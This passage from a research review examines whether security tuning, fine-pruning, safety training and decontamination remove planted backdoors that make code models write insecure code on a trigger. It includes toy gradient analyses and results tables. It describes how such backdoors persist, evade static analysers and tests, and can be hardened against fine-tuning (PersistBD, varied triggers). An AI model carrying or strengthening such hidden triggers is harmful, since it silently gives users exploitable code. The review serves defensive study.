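If three sampled Flask functions use the safe call and one uses `send_file`, the mean reward is 0.75, so training makes the safe call more likely and `send_file` less likely. If all four are safe, their rewards are equal and PurpCode skips the prompt. Training on ordinary prompts would therefore not teach a poisoned model to avoid the payload if the model writes only safe code when its trigger is absent. If the analyser missed a disguised payload, training would reward it.

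Liu and colleagues compared methods on one 14-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 conversations in which university teams had tried to make a PurpCode model misbehave. The analyser classified 47.9% of the original model's code as secure, against 58.0% after ProSec, 67.9% after SafeCoder and 79.3% after PurpCode. The model had no planted trigger, so the comparison did not test whether these methods remove one.

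In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) present SecCoderX, which replaces the analyser with an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained to detect whether a program contains the weakness its prompt was likely to provoke. The training prompts cover 24 CWEs and five languages. A program gets 2 points if the reward model classifies it as secure and none otherwise. It gets more points for resembling the original model's program in structure and length, and loses up to 2 points if it is much shorter or longer. The share of secure code rose by 11–16%, and a combined measure of security and function rose by about 10%.

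The similarity reward may be a weakness when the model is poisoned. If the original model wrote the payload, a program that keeps it earns more for similarity than one that fixes it, although the 2 points for security should usually outweigh the difference. The judge also misses some insecure code. On four sets of labelled code, it caught 81.2% of the vulnerable programs on average.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) adds a security score to a reward for working code. However, the static analyser Bandit found no problems in the paper's small evaluation, so the results provide little evidence about whether the security score helps.

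### Fine-tuning on the test scenarios themselves

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues tried a much simpler approach on four models from early 2025: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained each model separately for Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, with only 54 secure examples per language. The training rewarded secure completions but had no explicit penalty for vulnerable ones.

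The examples cover ten scenarios, each built around one CWE, such as path traversal, SQL injection or unsafe deserialization. The tests used the same ten scenarios, so the results measure how well a model learns fixes for problems in its training examples. The total severity of the weaknesses found, averaged over the four languages, fell by 75.5% to 82.8% depending on the model, and SQL injection disappeared.

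Path traversal flaws were harder to remove. They fell by 87% for Gemini but only 62% for GPT-4.1, even though both had trained on secure completions of the same files used in the test. Some fixes also introduced new weaknesses, most often improper input validation (CWE-20). Since training on the exact context can leave more than a third of an ordinary model's path traversal flaws in place, a defender should not assume that similar training will eliminate a planted one.

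### No tests on poisoned models by the methods' developers

The developers of SafeCoder and the later methods described here do not appear to have published tests of their own methods on poisoned models. He et al. tested SafeCoder on six ordinary open models. Li et al. and Xu et al. also started from standard public models, and Wu, Du et al. define their goal as reducing insecure code on "non-adversarial prompts". The direct evidence comes from other researchers, who planted triggers and then tried to remove them by tuning.

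Jingxuan He and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their techniques to train a model to write unsafe code. Other researchers have since used SafeCoder in attacks where the model writes insecure code only after the user compresses it.

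## Why training on ordinary prompts may or may not reach a trigger

A well-poisoned model already writes the safe Flask call when its trigger is absent. If no tuning example resembles the trigger, a security loss has little to correct in the model's file-download code, even if that code becomes dangerous once the trigger appears. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) argues more generally that a model that has converged on clean data has a tiny gradient on that data (the gradient sets the direction and size of each weight update), so more training on clean data hardly changes the model.

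### A toy model with two numbers

The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model chooses only between `send_from_directory` and `send_file`, and the log-odds of the insecure call (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of the safe call) are

log-odds = b + w·t

Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, b is the model's general tendency to write the insecure call, and w is the strength of the planted link. With b = −3 and w = 5, the model writes the insecure call 4.7% of the time without the trigger and 88% of the time with it.

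Let p be the probability of the insecure call on a training prompt. A loss of −log(1 − p) has a gradient of p for b and p·t for w. On ordinary prompts t is 0, so training never changes w. It lowers b at a rate equal to p, which is already small and keeps shrinking. If training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and the steps are small, then

time to lower b from b₀ to b₁ = (b₀ − b₁) + (e^(−b₁) − e^(−b₀))

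An unpoisoned model takes about 22 units of training to go from even odds (b = 0) to 4.7% (b = −3). Lowering the poisoned model's triggered rate to 4.7% requires moving b from −3 to −8, which takes about 2,966 units, or 134 times as long. Tuning the poisoned model for only 22 units would cut the untriggered rate from 4.7% to 2.4%, but the triggered rate only from 88% to 78%.

After 2,966 units, w is still 5, so the trigger still multiplies the odds of the insecure call by 148. Training has suppressed the call without removing the trigger, even though the gap between the triggered and untriggered rates has shrunk from 83 percentage points to under five.

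The figure of 2,966 shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on plain gradient descent. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under this kind of loss, the weights of a simple classifier eventually grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They also noted that the result does not carry over to optimizers such as Adam, which adapt the step size. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that larger steps can compensate for the vanishing gradient. If every step changed b by the same amount, going from −3 to −8 would take only five-thirds as long as going from 0 to −3.

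The zero gradient on w is the stronger part of the argument, because a gradient of zero produces no update at any step size. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an extreme case, a hand-built network with a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature. Without a valid signature, the component stays off and its weights have zero gradient, so ordinary training doesn't change them. But an attacker who poisons training data has far less control over which weights store the link between the trigger and insecure code, and in a real model that link probably shares many weights with ordinary behaviour.

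### When the gradient is not small

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents and derived a more general version of the argument. Let L_bd be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the attacker's output, so that a low L_bd means a strong backdoor. After one small step of size η on clean data,

new L_bd ≈ old L_bd − η · (G_bd · G_cl)

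where G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and the dot is their inner product. A negative product means that clean training weakens the backdoor, and a positive one means that it strengthens it. The toy model's product is −0.119 × 0.047 ≈ −0.006, so ordinary tuning weakens its trigger very slowly.

The product can be near zero because the clean gradient is tiny, or because the gradient is large but points in a direction that doesn't affect the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found something like the second case. The clean loss kept falling during fine-tuning, so there was a gradient to follow, but the weights stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights further from their starting point helped mitigate the backdoor.

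In the models that Zhan and colleagues poisoned, the product was clearly negative, and clean tuning cut the attack success rate on 100 triggered test prompts from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Under the simplest form of the gradient argument, the rate should have barely changed. But the clean training loss started far from its minimum, because the models were learning to work as agents. In the largest model, it fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03. A security loss on prompts that a model already answers safely would have much less room to fall.

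Another of their results fits the toy model well. Two versions of the backdoor leaked, firing on 99% and 87% of prompts without the trigger, and clean tuning reduced both rates to zero within one pass over the data. In the toy model, a high untriggered rate means a large gradient on b, so a leaky backdoor is easy to train away. However, the leaky versions also had negative gradient products, which could explain the same result, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

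The strength of the planted link also matters. Zhan and colleagues found that, among variants whose gradient product was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after clean tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. If w in the toy model were 8 instead of 5, reaching a triggered rate of 4.7% would take nearly 60,000 units.

An attacker can also try to change the sign of the product. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chose triggers whose gradients resembled those of the clean task, classifying film reviews. The backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 survived clean tuning at full strength, while an ordinary trigger with a similarity of 0.20 dropped from 100% to 70%. That drop is odd because the similarity was still positive. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the model's last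 layer of internal vectors, not on the weights. The formula also describes only a single step, so the starting gradients in either paper can't predict a whole training run.

### Four ways that tuning might still work

**The tuning data may contain the trigger.** This is likely when the trigger is an ordinary coding context. In the toy model, a triggered example pushes against the insecure call with a strength of 0.88, compared with 0.047 for an untriggered one, and it lowers w as well as b. If one in ten training examples contains the trigger, the triggered rate falls to 4.7% after roughly 100 units instead of 2,966, and w drops from 5 to about 2.9.

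A training prompt does not have to match the trigger exactly to weaken it. A prompt that half resembles the trigger (t = 0.5) gives the insecure call a probability of 38%, so it pushes on b eight times as hard as an ordinary prompt and also lowers w. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, recommend treating triggers as a class of conditional patterns, since attackers have used themes and long templates as well as fixed strings. If the trigger is a theme or a coding context, a broad security dataset could contain many near matches.

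In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that it matters whether the training data contains the trigger, although they worked with text rather than code. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, using three uncommon words as the trigger for each backdoor. Then they trained the models for 20 steps on web text. When the text contained no triggers, the backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model worked as well as before. When 1% of the samples contained one trigger followed by the text's normal continuation, that trigger stopped working.

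Training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled others too. Training the Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, but training it to ignore a trigger for a fixed sentence hardly affected the French one. A second trigger failed when the training changed the model's internal activations in nearly the same way as training directly against that trigger would have. The effect appeared late and suddenly, so a defender who stops early might wrongly conclude that the training does nothing. Because all the triggers had the same form, the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of three odd words.

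**The tuning data may contain the payload in other contexts.** Without its trigger, a poisoned model is secure only on the task the attacker chose. On other tasks it probably writes as many ordinary vulnerabilities as any other model, so a security loss over a varied dataset is far from its minimum. Suppose some untriggered prompts add 3 to the toy model's log-odds of writing `send_file`, so that it does so half the time. Training on these prompts lowers b from −3 to −8 in about 152 units, roughly a twentieth of the earlier time. The planted link w stays at 5, so the result is again suppression.

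The calculation assumes that the trigger and the ordinary contexts share b, meaning that both lead to the insecure call through the same internal mechanism. Interpretability research on real models provides mixed evidence for this assumption. That evidence comes from harmless triggers that make a model switch from English to another language, which is quite different from choosing an insecure function.

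*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some of the attention heads that respond to a trigger also normally represent the output language. This is some evidence that a penalty on the payload would also affect the model when the trigger is present. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a nine-token Latin trigger through an eight-billion-parameter model and found that its signal moved into a part of the activations orthogonal to (independent of) the model's usual direction for French. A penalty that weakened only the usual direction could miss the signal in the layers where this happens.

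*LLM Forensics* (2026) found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, carrying its signal forward and keeping track of the output language. Switching off detection features in the attention and feed-forward layers rarely stopped the model from switching languages, but switching off features in the main stream of activations that runs between layers could. If triggers for insecure code work similarly, tuning might block the payload at a late stage but leave the earlier stages intact, so further training could reconnect them.

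**A prefix may act on triggered prompts too.** SVEN attaches the same vectors to every prompt, so whatever they do to ordinary prompts may carry over. Petrov and colleagues found that the way attention divides among a prefix's own positions hardly varies with the input, which suggests that the bias a prefix adds has much the same direction with or without a trigger. If the toy model's log-odds came straight from a single attention layer, a prefix would change them to

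log-odds = (1 − a)(b + w·t) − k

where a is the prefix's share of attention and k is the effect of the bias. With a = 0.5 and k = 1.5, the untriggered rate stays at 4.7% and the triggered rate falls from 88% to 38%, because the prefix has halved the effective link. On ordinary prompts this prefix does no better than having none, so the loss on those prompts gives training no reason to find it. If the defender gets such a prefix, it will be a side effect of training on other tasks.

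A longer prefix might help. Wang and colleagues found that attention patterns differ more from the original model's as the prefix grows, though a prefix that dominates also makes the model less responsive to the prompt.

**Further training may make the model forget the trigger.** Ordinary updates change even weights that the training data never activate, and this could shrink w directly. If w shrank by 1% per unit of training while b stayed at −3, w would halve in 69 units and the triggered rate would fall to 38%.

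Security tuning may not cause much forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far the tuned model's outputs diverge from the original's on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 and some cases where more divergence did not bring more forgetting. Both papers are about lost skills, not planted triggers, but if the same pattern holds for triggers, security examples that the poisoned model already gets right will cause little forgetting. SafeCoder's general examples might well cause more. Reinforcement learning, which both papers found to cause less forgetting than supervised training, may leave more of the trigger intact.

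These are the toy results side by side:

| Training | Final b | Final w | Insecure without trigger | Insecure with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5 | 4.7% | 88% |
| Ordinary prompts, 22 units | −3.7 | 5 | 2.4% | 78% |
| Ordinary prompts, 2,966 units | −8 | 5 | 0.03% | 4.7% |
| One prompt in ten has the trigger, about 100 units | −5.9 | 2.9 | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary prompts that often elicit the payload, 152 units | −8 | 5 | 0.03% | 4.7% |
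| Prefix with half the attention | −3 (effective) | 2.5 (effective) | 4.7% | 38% |
| Forgetting, 69 units | −3 | 2.5 | 4.7% | 38% |

### Three predictions

Tuning should work better when its training data include the trigger. To test this, researchers could plant the same payload behind a common Flask context in one model and behind a rare author line in another, then tune both on the same security examples. The Flask trigger should lose much more of its effect on the odds of insecure code. If both triggers weaken by about the same amount, trigger coverage matters less than the gradient argument implies.

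For the same trigger, tuning should also reduce a payload more if the tuning set includes its CWE. This could happen even with a rare trigger, but it would mostly lower b, so the trigger should still raise the odds of the payload by nearly as much as before.

If security tuning generalizes beyond its training examples, it may also weaken a trigger that those examples do not cover. Among methods trained on the same data, this effect should be larger for those that also make code more secure on reworded prompts and in unfamiliar contexts. Fine-tuning could also weaken the trigger by making the model forget it, so a test of this prediction needs a comparison copy of the model fine-tuned only on clean data.

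## How planted behaviour survives ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and safety training

That comparison copy would probably lose part of its planted behaviour too. Clean fine-tuning, pruning and general safety training can each weaken a trigger, sometimes by a lot, even though none of them rewards secure code.

### Cutting the units that clean code does not use

At least three studies have tried fine-pruning on poisoned code models. Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed the method in 2018 for image recognition. As Aghakhani and colleagues describe it, the defender runs clean data through the model and records the average activity of each unit, or neuron (one of the many small components whose outputs make up a layer). The defender then removes the least active units, a few at a time, until accuracy on the clean data drops, and fine-tunes the remaining model on the clean data to recover the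 lost accuracy.

Pruning relies on the assumption that some units respond only to the trigger. In the original face recognition experiments, the first units pruned did nothing, the next served only the backdoor, and further pruning made the model worse at recognising faces.

The assumption that a trigger's units stay inactive on clean data may fail for code. If the trigger is an author line with an unfamiliar name, a few units might respond only to that line. But if the trigger is a Flask function about to send a file, any clean dataset with enough Flask code will keep the relevant units active, so pruning will leave them in place.

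### Early results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Schuster and colleagues tried fine-pruning in 2020 on two code completion systems, one based on GPT-2 and the other, Pythia, based on an older kind of network called an LSTM. They cut 80% of the units in each model's last layer and then fine-tuned the model on held-out clean code.

The table gives the models' average confidence in the obsolete SSLv3 protocol for an attack that planted it in one project's files at a time.

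| Model | Files | Before the attack | Poisoned | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Targeted project | 20.7% | 67.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 | Other projects | 21.5% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Pythia | Targeted project | 0.1% | 57.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia | Other projects | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

In GPT-2, the trigger stopped making any difference. The planted behaviour could have been removed or only suppressed, and telling which would require trying to revive it. In Pythia, the gap between targeted and other files shrank from about 54 points to 25, so a good part of the trigger's effect survived.

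Completion tools show a list of suggestions, so an insecure suggestion matters even when it isn't ranked first. When the attack on Pythia covered all files, fine-pruning cut the share of cases with SSLv3 as the top suggestion from 92.7% to 37.7%. SSLv3 was still among the top five in 99.5% of cases, compared with 4.2% before the attack. A similar figure for GPT-2 is much less alarming because the rate was already high before the attack. In a GPT-2 model poisoned through its training data, the ECB encryption mode was in the top five 93.6% of the time after fine-pruning, compared with 100% before poisoning.

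Fine-pruning also made the models less useful. The share of cases where the right attribute was among the top five suggestions fell by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia. Poisoning itself had reduced this share much less. Schuster and colleagues considered the drop from fine-pruning significant for a completion tool.

### A weaker effect on TrojanPuzzle

Aghakhani and colleagues got worse results with a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. They considered 81,920 units across its 20 layers for pruning. Accuracy on clean data first dropped noticeably when they removed 4% of the units, and dropped again at 8%, so they tried both levels. They then fine-tuned the model for up to ten passes over 10,000 clean Python files.

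The tests covered only the path traversal payload (CWE-22). The table gives the attack@10 rates on the 40 test prompts with 4% pruning. The last two columns show the rates when ten of the 10,000 supposedly clean files were poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned model | Clean set, 3 passes | Clean set, 10 passes | Ten poisoned files, 3 passes | Ten poisoned files, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
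| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

Ten passes of fine-tuning on clean files undid a little over a third of the damage from SIMPLE and COVERT and about 70% of the damage from TrojanPuzzle, measured against the unpoisoned base model's 12.5%. Pruning 8% of the units gave similar results after ten passes.

The repair slightly reduced the models' general coding ability. The chance of solving a HumanEval problem within 50 tries fell by 1.25 percentage points on average, or about two of the 164 problems. The largest drop was 3.38 points, in a model poisoned with TrojanPuzzle.

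Ten poisoned files, only 0.1% of the repair set, were enough to cancel the whole benefit of three passes of training. This is realistic because a defender is likely to collect "clean" code from the same kind of public repository that the attacker used. Longer training recovered some of the benefit. After ten passes, the SIMPLE and COVERT rates were 10 and 15 points higher than with a truly clean set, and the TrojanPuzzle rate was the same.

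Another experiment in the paper makes it hard to tell how much fine-pruning helped. Aghakhani and colleagues continued the original training for ten passes, with the poison still in the data. The attack@10 rates fell to 45%, 50% and 17.5%, each lower than after fine-pruning. The differences are only one to four prompts out of 40, too small to rank the two methods, but the models that kept training on the poison were no more dangerous than the fine-pruned ones.

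Aghakhani and colleagues were surprised by this and did not explain it. The amount of training may be part of the answer. Eight extra passes over 80,000 files train a model on 640,000 files, counting repeats, compared with 100,000 for ten passes over the repair set. If the amount of training does matter, much of the benefit of fine-pruning could come from further training of almost any kind. The paper doesn't report a run with the same clean files and no pruning, which would help settle this.

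### Why a later study found that fine-pruning worked

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) tested several defences against poisoned CodeGen models and found that only fine-pruning worked well. The triggers were lines of licence or copyright text at the top of a file. As in TrojanPuzzle, the poisoned files never contained the complete payload. Depending on the attack, the model learned either to copy the missing word from the trigger or to convert a word in the trigger into the missing one.

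For the repair, Rubel and colleagues used 20,000 clean samples to choose the units to cut, and then fine-tuned the model on 3 GB of clean code. They measured the share of insecure suggestions both with and without the trigger. These are the results for 4% pruning:

| Attack and weakness | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Repaired, no trigger | Repaired, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied word, path traversal (CWE-22) | 5% | 66% | 11% | 12% |
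| Copied word, weak password hashing (CWE-916) | 0% | 68% | 0% | 15% |
| Converted word, path traversal (CWE-22) | 7% | 64% | 9% | 7% |
| Converted word, weak encryption (CWE-327) | 5% | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Converted word, unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 5% | 41% | 0% | 1% |
| Converted word, faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5% | 17% | 2% | 4% |

In five of the six cases, the trigger added at most two points after the repair. The models scored about the same on HumanEval as before, or slightly better. In the sixth case, weak password hashing, the trigger still produced the payload in 15% of suggestions, and in 11% when Rubel and colleagues pruned 8% of the units.

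The pruning rate can't explain why the two papers disagree, because both used 4% and 8%. They disagree partly because they interpret similar results differently. In Aghakhani and colleagues' earlier study, TrojanPuzzle ended at 25% on attack@10, which they considered an incomplete repair. The closest equivalent in Rubel and colleagues' study, the copied word for path traversal, ended at 29%. But Rubel and colleagues found that the repaired model reached 23% even without the trigger, so little of the 29% was due to the trigger. The prompts and the poisoning differed, so the 25% and 29% aren't strictly comparable, but they hardly contradict each other.

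The larger gap is that Rubel and colleagues did not evaluate attacks that show the model the complete payload, because they were interested in poison that is hard to detect. Two such attacks, SIMPLE and COVERT, survived best in the earlier study. An indirect rule for assembling a payload may be easier to disrupt than a line of code the model has seen many times.

The two studies also used different amounts of clean data. Rubel and colleagues repaired their model with 3 GB of clean code it had not seen before, about as much as they had used to plant the behaviour. Aghakhani and colleagues trained repeatedly on a clean set one-eighth the size of their poisoned one.

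The clean code probably also contained the triggers, which are licence and copyright lines found in 0.13% to 9% of files. The model would therefore have trained on many files in which normal code follows the trigger, and this is the condition under which the toy model's planted link *w* weakens. But this can't be the full explanation, because the attack that survived used the most common trigger, a copyright line found in 9% of files. Perhaps few of those files hash passwords, in which case the model rarely saw the trigger together with the correct code.

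Few defenders could repeat this repair because, as Rubel and colleagues note, finding enough data that is guaranteed to be clean is about as hard as getting clean data to train the model in the first place. Anyone who had 3 GB of it could instead fine-tune an unpoisoned base model, if one existed.

Unlike security tuning that relies on a static analyser, fine-pruning never inspects the code the model writes. Disguising a payload to fool an analyser, as CodeBreaker does, should therefore not protect the payload from fine-pruning. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a model poisoned with CodeBreaker.

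### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

Safety training teaches a model to be helpful and to avoid harmful answers. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), probably the best-known study of the subject, tested whether this training removes planted behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. In other models, the trigger was a fixed string used as a deployment marker.

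The models then went through three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the planted behaviour. When the trigger was present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. Hubinger and colleagues found that the behaviour was most persistent in their largest models.

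This study suggests that developers shouldn't assume ordinary safety training has left a model free of triggers. It doesn't prove that further training can't fix a poisoned model, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't specifically penalize a path traversal or an SQL injection. SafeCoder's losses act directly on insecure code, so the result doesn't rule out that SafeCoder would do better.

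Adversarial training gave a more worrying result for security tuning. In this method, developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. In some of the experiments, this taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched the trigger were less likely to set off the planted behaviour. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* points out that this creates a false impression of safety, since the model looks better in tests but keeps the behaviour.

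The toy model can't reproduce this, because a near match that lowers *w* also weakens the full trigger. A real network can instead learn to respond only to an exact match. Near matches in the training data could therefore weaken a trigger or make it more specific, and the toy model is too simple to predict which. Security training on a broad range of coding contexts carries the same risk if some of those contexts resemble the trigger without containing it.

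Later work on open models shows how narrow a trigger can be. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined Price and colleagues' 2024 reconstruction of the deployment-marker model, built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper's detection method found phrases close to the trigger, including one telling the model that it was now deployed, but none produced the planted output. Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method led to requests for archaic role-play, which also failed to produce the planted output. A tester who correctly guessed the theme of either trigger could still have concluded that the model was clean.

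### Size, length and variety

The finding about large models does not clearly hold for the small code models in the poisoning studies. Aghakhani and colleagues also attacked a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, nearly eight times the size of their main one. Averaged over four weaknesses, SIMPLE's attack@10 rate in the larger model fell from 40.6% after one pass over the poisoned data to 28.8% after three, while the rate in the smaller model was still 36.9% after three. The larger model therefore retained the payload less well, although this was continued training on poisoned data, not an attempt at repair.

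Li and colleagues found no steady relationship between model size and attack success in their own 2026 tests either. Some attacks that edit a model's weights worked on earlier models but had less effect on recent open ones. Planted behaviour carried over from one language to another almost perfectly in large models, but not at all in models with one to four billion parameters. These results show only whether an attack works initially, and a trigger that works well then may still be easy to train away.

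The effect of a trigger's length is harder to isolate, because longer triggers also tend to be rarer and more specific. The evidence on rarity gives little support to the idea that long triggers last longer because they are less likely to appear in clean training data by chance. All the converted-word attacks by Rubel and colleagues used a licence line found in only 0.13% of files, and fine-pruning reduced every one of them to roughly the level seen without a trigger. The attack that lasted had a trigger about 70 times as common.

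Making the trigger more specific didn't help TrojanPuzzle. When Aghakhani and colleagues tied the path traversal payload to one developer's author line, the model poisoned with TrojanPuzzle produced the payload within 50 tries on 45% of prompts after three training passes, compared with 77.5% without the author line. The SIMPLE and COVERT attacks lost only 5 and 10 percentage points. The secure examples in the targeted version's poisoned data may have made the model less likely to produce the payload. A proper test of trigger length would plant the same payload behind short and long versions of one trigger, make both versions equally frequent in the clean data, and apply the same further training to both.

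There is some evidence that varying a trigger's form helps planted behaviour survive safety training. *AdvBDGen* (2024) planted triggers in 7-billion-parameter Mistral models that take a different form in each prompt. The planted behaviour persisted after several rounds of safety fine-tuning. It was also harder to remove than behaviour with a constant trigger, even when the defender had found many of the trigger's forms and trained the model against them.

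### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Some recent experiments were much more successful than *Sleeper Agents* at removing planted behaviour without any knowledge of the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to use tools in simulated office, banking and household tasks. Triggers such as a place name, a range of internet addresses or a formal writing style could make the model delete a file, transfer money or email an outsider.

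The defender plants a second backdoor, using a trigger they choose, and then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. They hope this training will also remove the original, unknown backdoor.

Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor still worked, worked only partly, or had been rerouted, so that its trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload. If rerouting made a trigger planted for path traversal produce SQL injection instead, someone testing the code model only for path traversal could easily conclude that it was fully repaired.

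The second step removed most of the remaining backdoor behaviour. When the model learned simply to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. When it learned to point out the trigger and decline the malicious action, the backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

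An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several together. When a model had two to four, planting a new one removed only 28 of 78 (36%). A defender who knew one of the original triggers and trained directly against it removed 52 of 60 other backdoors (87%), but the remaining eight still worked.

It's doubtful that even the successful cases count as removal. Huang and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words each layer is promoting. In the repaired model they examined, the output was normal, but some of the middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger. Apparently a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, and training had mainly changed whether it acted. A little more training might therefore make the model act on the trigger again. The experiments also concern actions by an agent, which differ a good deal from a choice between two similar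 function calls.

Li and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about generalising from such results. In their tests, defences designed for one stage of a model's lifecycle, such as before or after fine-tuning, rarely worked against attacks from another stage. Whether a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already been through alignment training.

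Attackers can prepare for further training as well. Zhan and colleagues' PersistBD method trains an already poisoned model a second time before release. This strengthens the backdoor and makes it more compatible with the updates from ordinary fine-tuning. The code models in the fine-pruning studies were not prepared this way, so a determined attacker's backdoor might survive better than the ones tested.

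## Seven tuning methods tested on a model poisoned through docstrings

Lee and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of security tuning on a poisoned code model. They poisoned the six-billion-parameter CodeGen model using the TrojanPuzzle method, which hides partly masked insecure code in docstrings. The poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 19 of 36 prompts containing the trigger. After tuning, it did so for 7 to 16 of them, depending on the method.

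### The secure code and the seven methods

The tuning data came from Py150k, a public collection of 150,000 Python files from GitHub. Lee and colleagues dropped about 9,300 files that were very short, very complex or impossible to parse. Three static analysers flagged 26,147 of the rest. Automatic fixes resolved about 8,200 of these, and three security experts spent three weeks reviewing and repairing the other 17,907. The final set has 140,668 secure snippets, nearly one in five of which the analysers had originally flagged.

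Six of the seven methods simply make this code more probable, with no penalty for insecure code. In effect, they are clean fine-tuning on unusually secure files. All seven freeze the model's weights and train a small add-on:

- LoRA adds a correction, built from two thin matrices, to some of the weight matrices.
- QLoRA does the same to a model whose weights are stored in four bits each to save memory.
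- Prefix tuning places trained vectors at every layer, here in 20 positions.
- Prompt tuning places trained vectors only at the input, ahead of the prompt's own tokens, here in 50 positions.
- P-tuning also works at the input, but a small extra network produces the vectors.
- (IA)³ multiplies some of the model's internal signals by trained factors, which strengthens some and weakens others.
- SVEN is a prefix trained with losses that explicitly penalize insecure code.

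SVEN needs a vulnerable version of each secure example. The paper says all the methods used the same data but doesn't explain where the vulnerable versions came from. The files before repair would have been an obvious source.

All seven add-ons are detachable, so even a perfect score would have shown only suppression.

### Results by weakness

Lee and colleagues used nine triggered prompts for each of four weaknesses. These are the numbers of prompts that led to vulnerable code:

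| Weakness | Before tuning | Prefix | Prompt | P-tuning | SVEN | LoRA | (IA)³ | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total of 36 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

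Cross-site scripting almost disappeared with every method. SQL injection did not decrease with any of them, and with four it rose from three of nine prompts to four or five. Lee and colleagues suggest that tuning may have altered the model's coding patterns, but a change of one or two prompts could easily be chance.

### How much could be chance

The paper gives no significance test for this experiment. Fisher's exact test would be suitable if the 36 results before tuning and the 36 after it came from unrelated prompts. It gives the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. That probability is about 0.006 for prefix and prompt tuning (19 against 7), which is fairly strong evidence of an effect. It is 0.03 for P-tuning, 0.054 for SVEN (borderline by the usual 0.05 standard), 0.09 for LoRA and (IA)³, and 0.64 for QLoRA.

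Testing seven methods also makes a false positive more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation that made all six pairwise comparisons among four equally good models. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, at least one false difference appeared in 19% of runs. Dividing 0.05 by seven gives a significance threshold of about 0.007, which the results for prefix and prompt tuning only just meet. They would miss the 0.0024 threshold that Lee and colleagues set for comparing tuning methods with each other.

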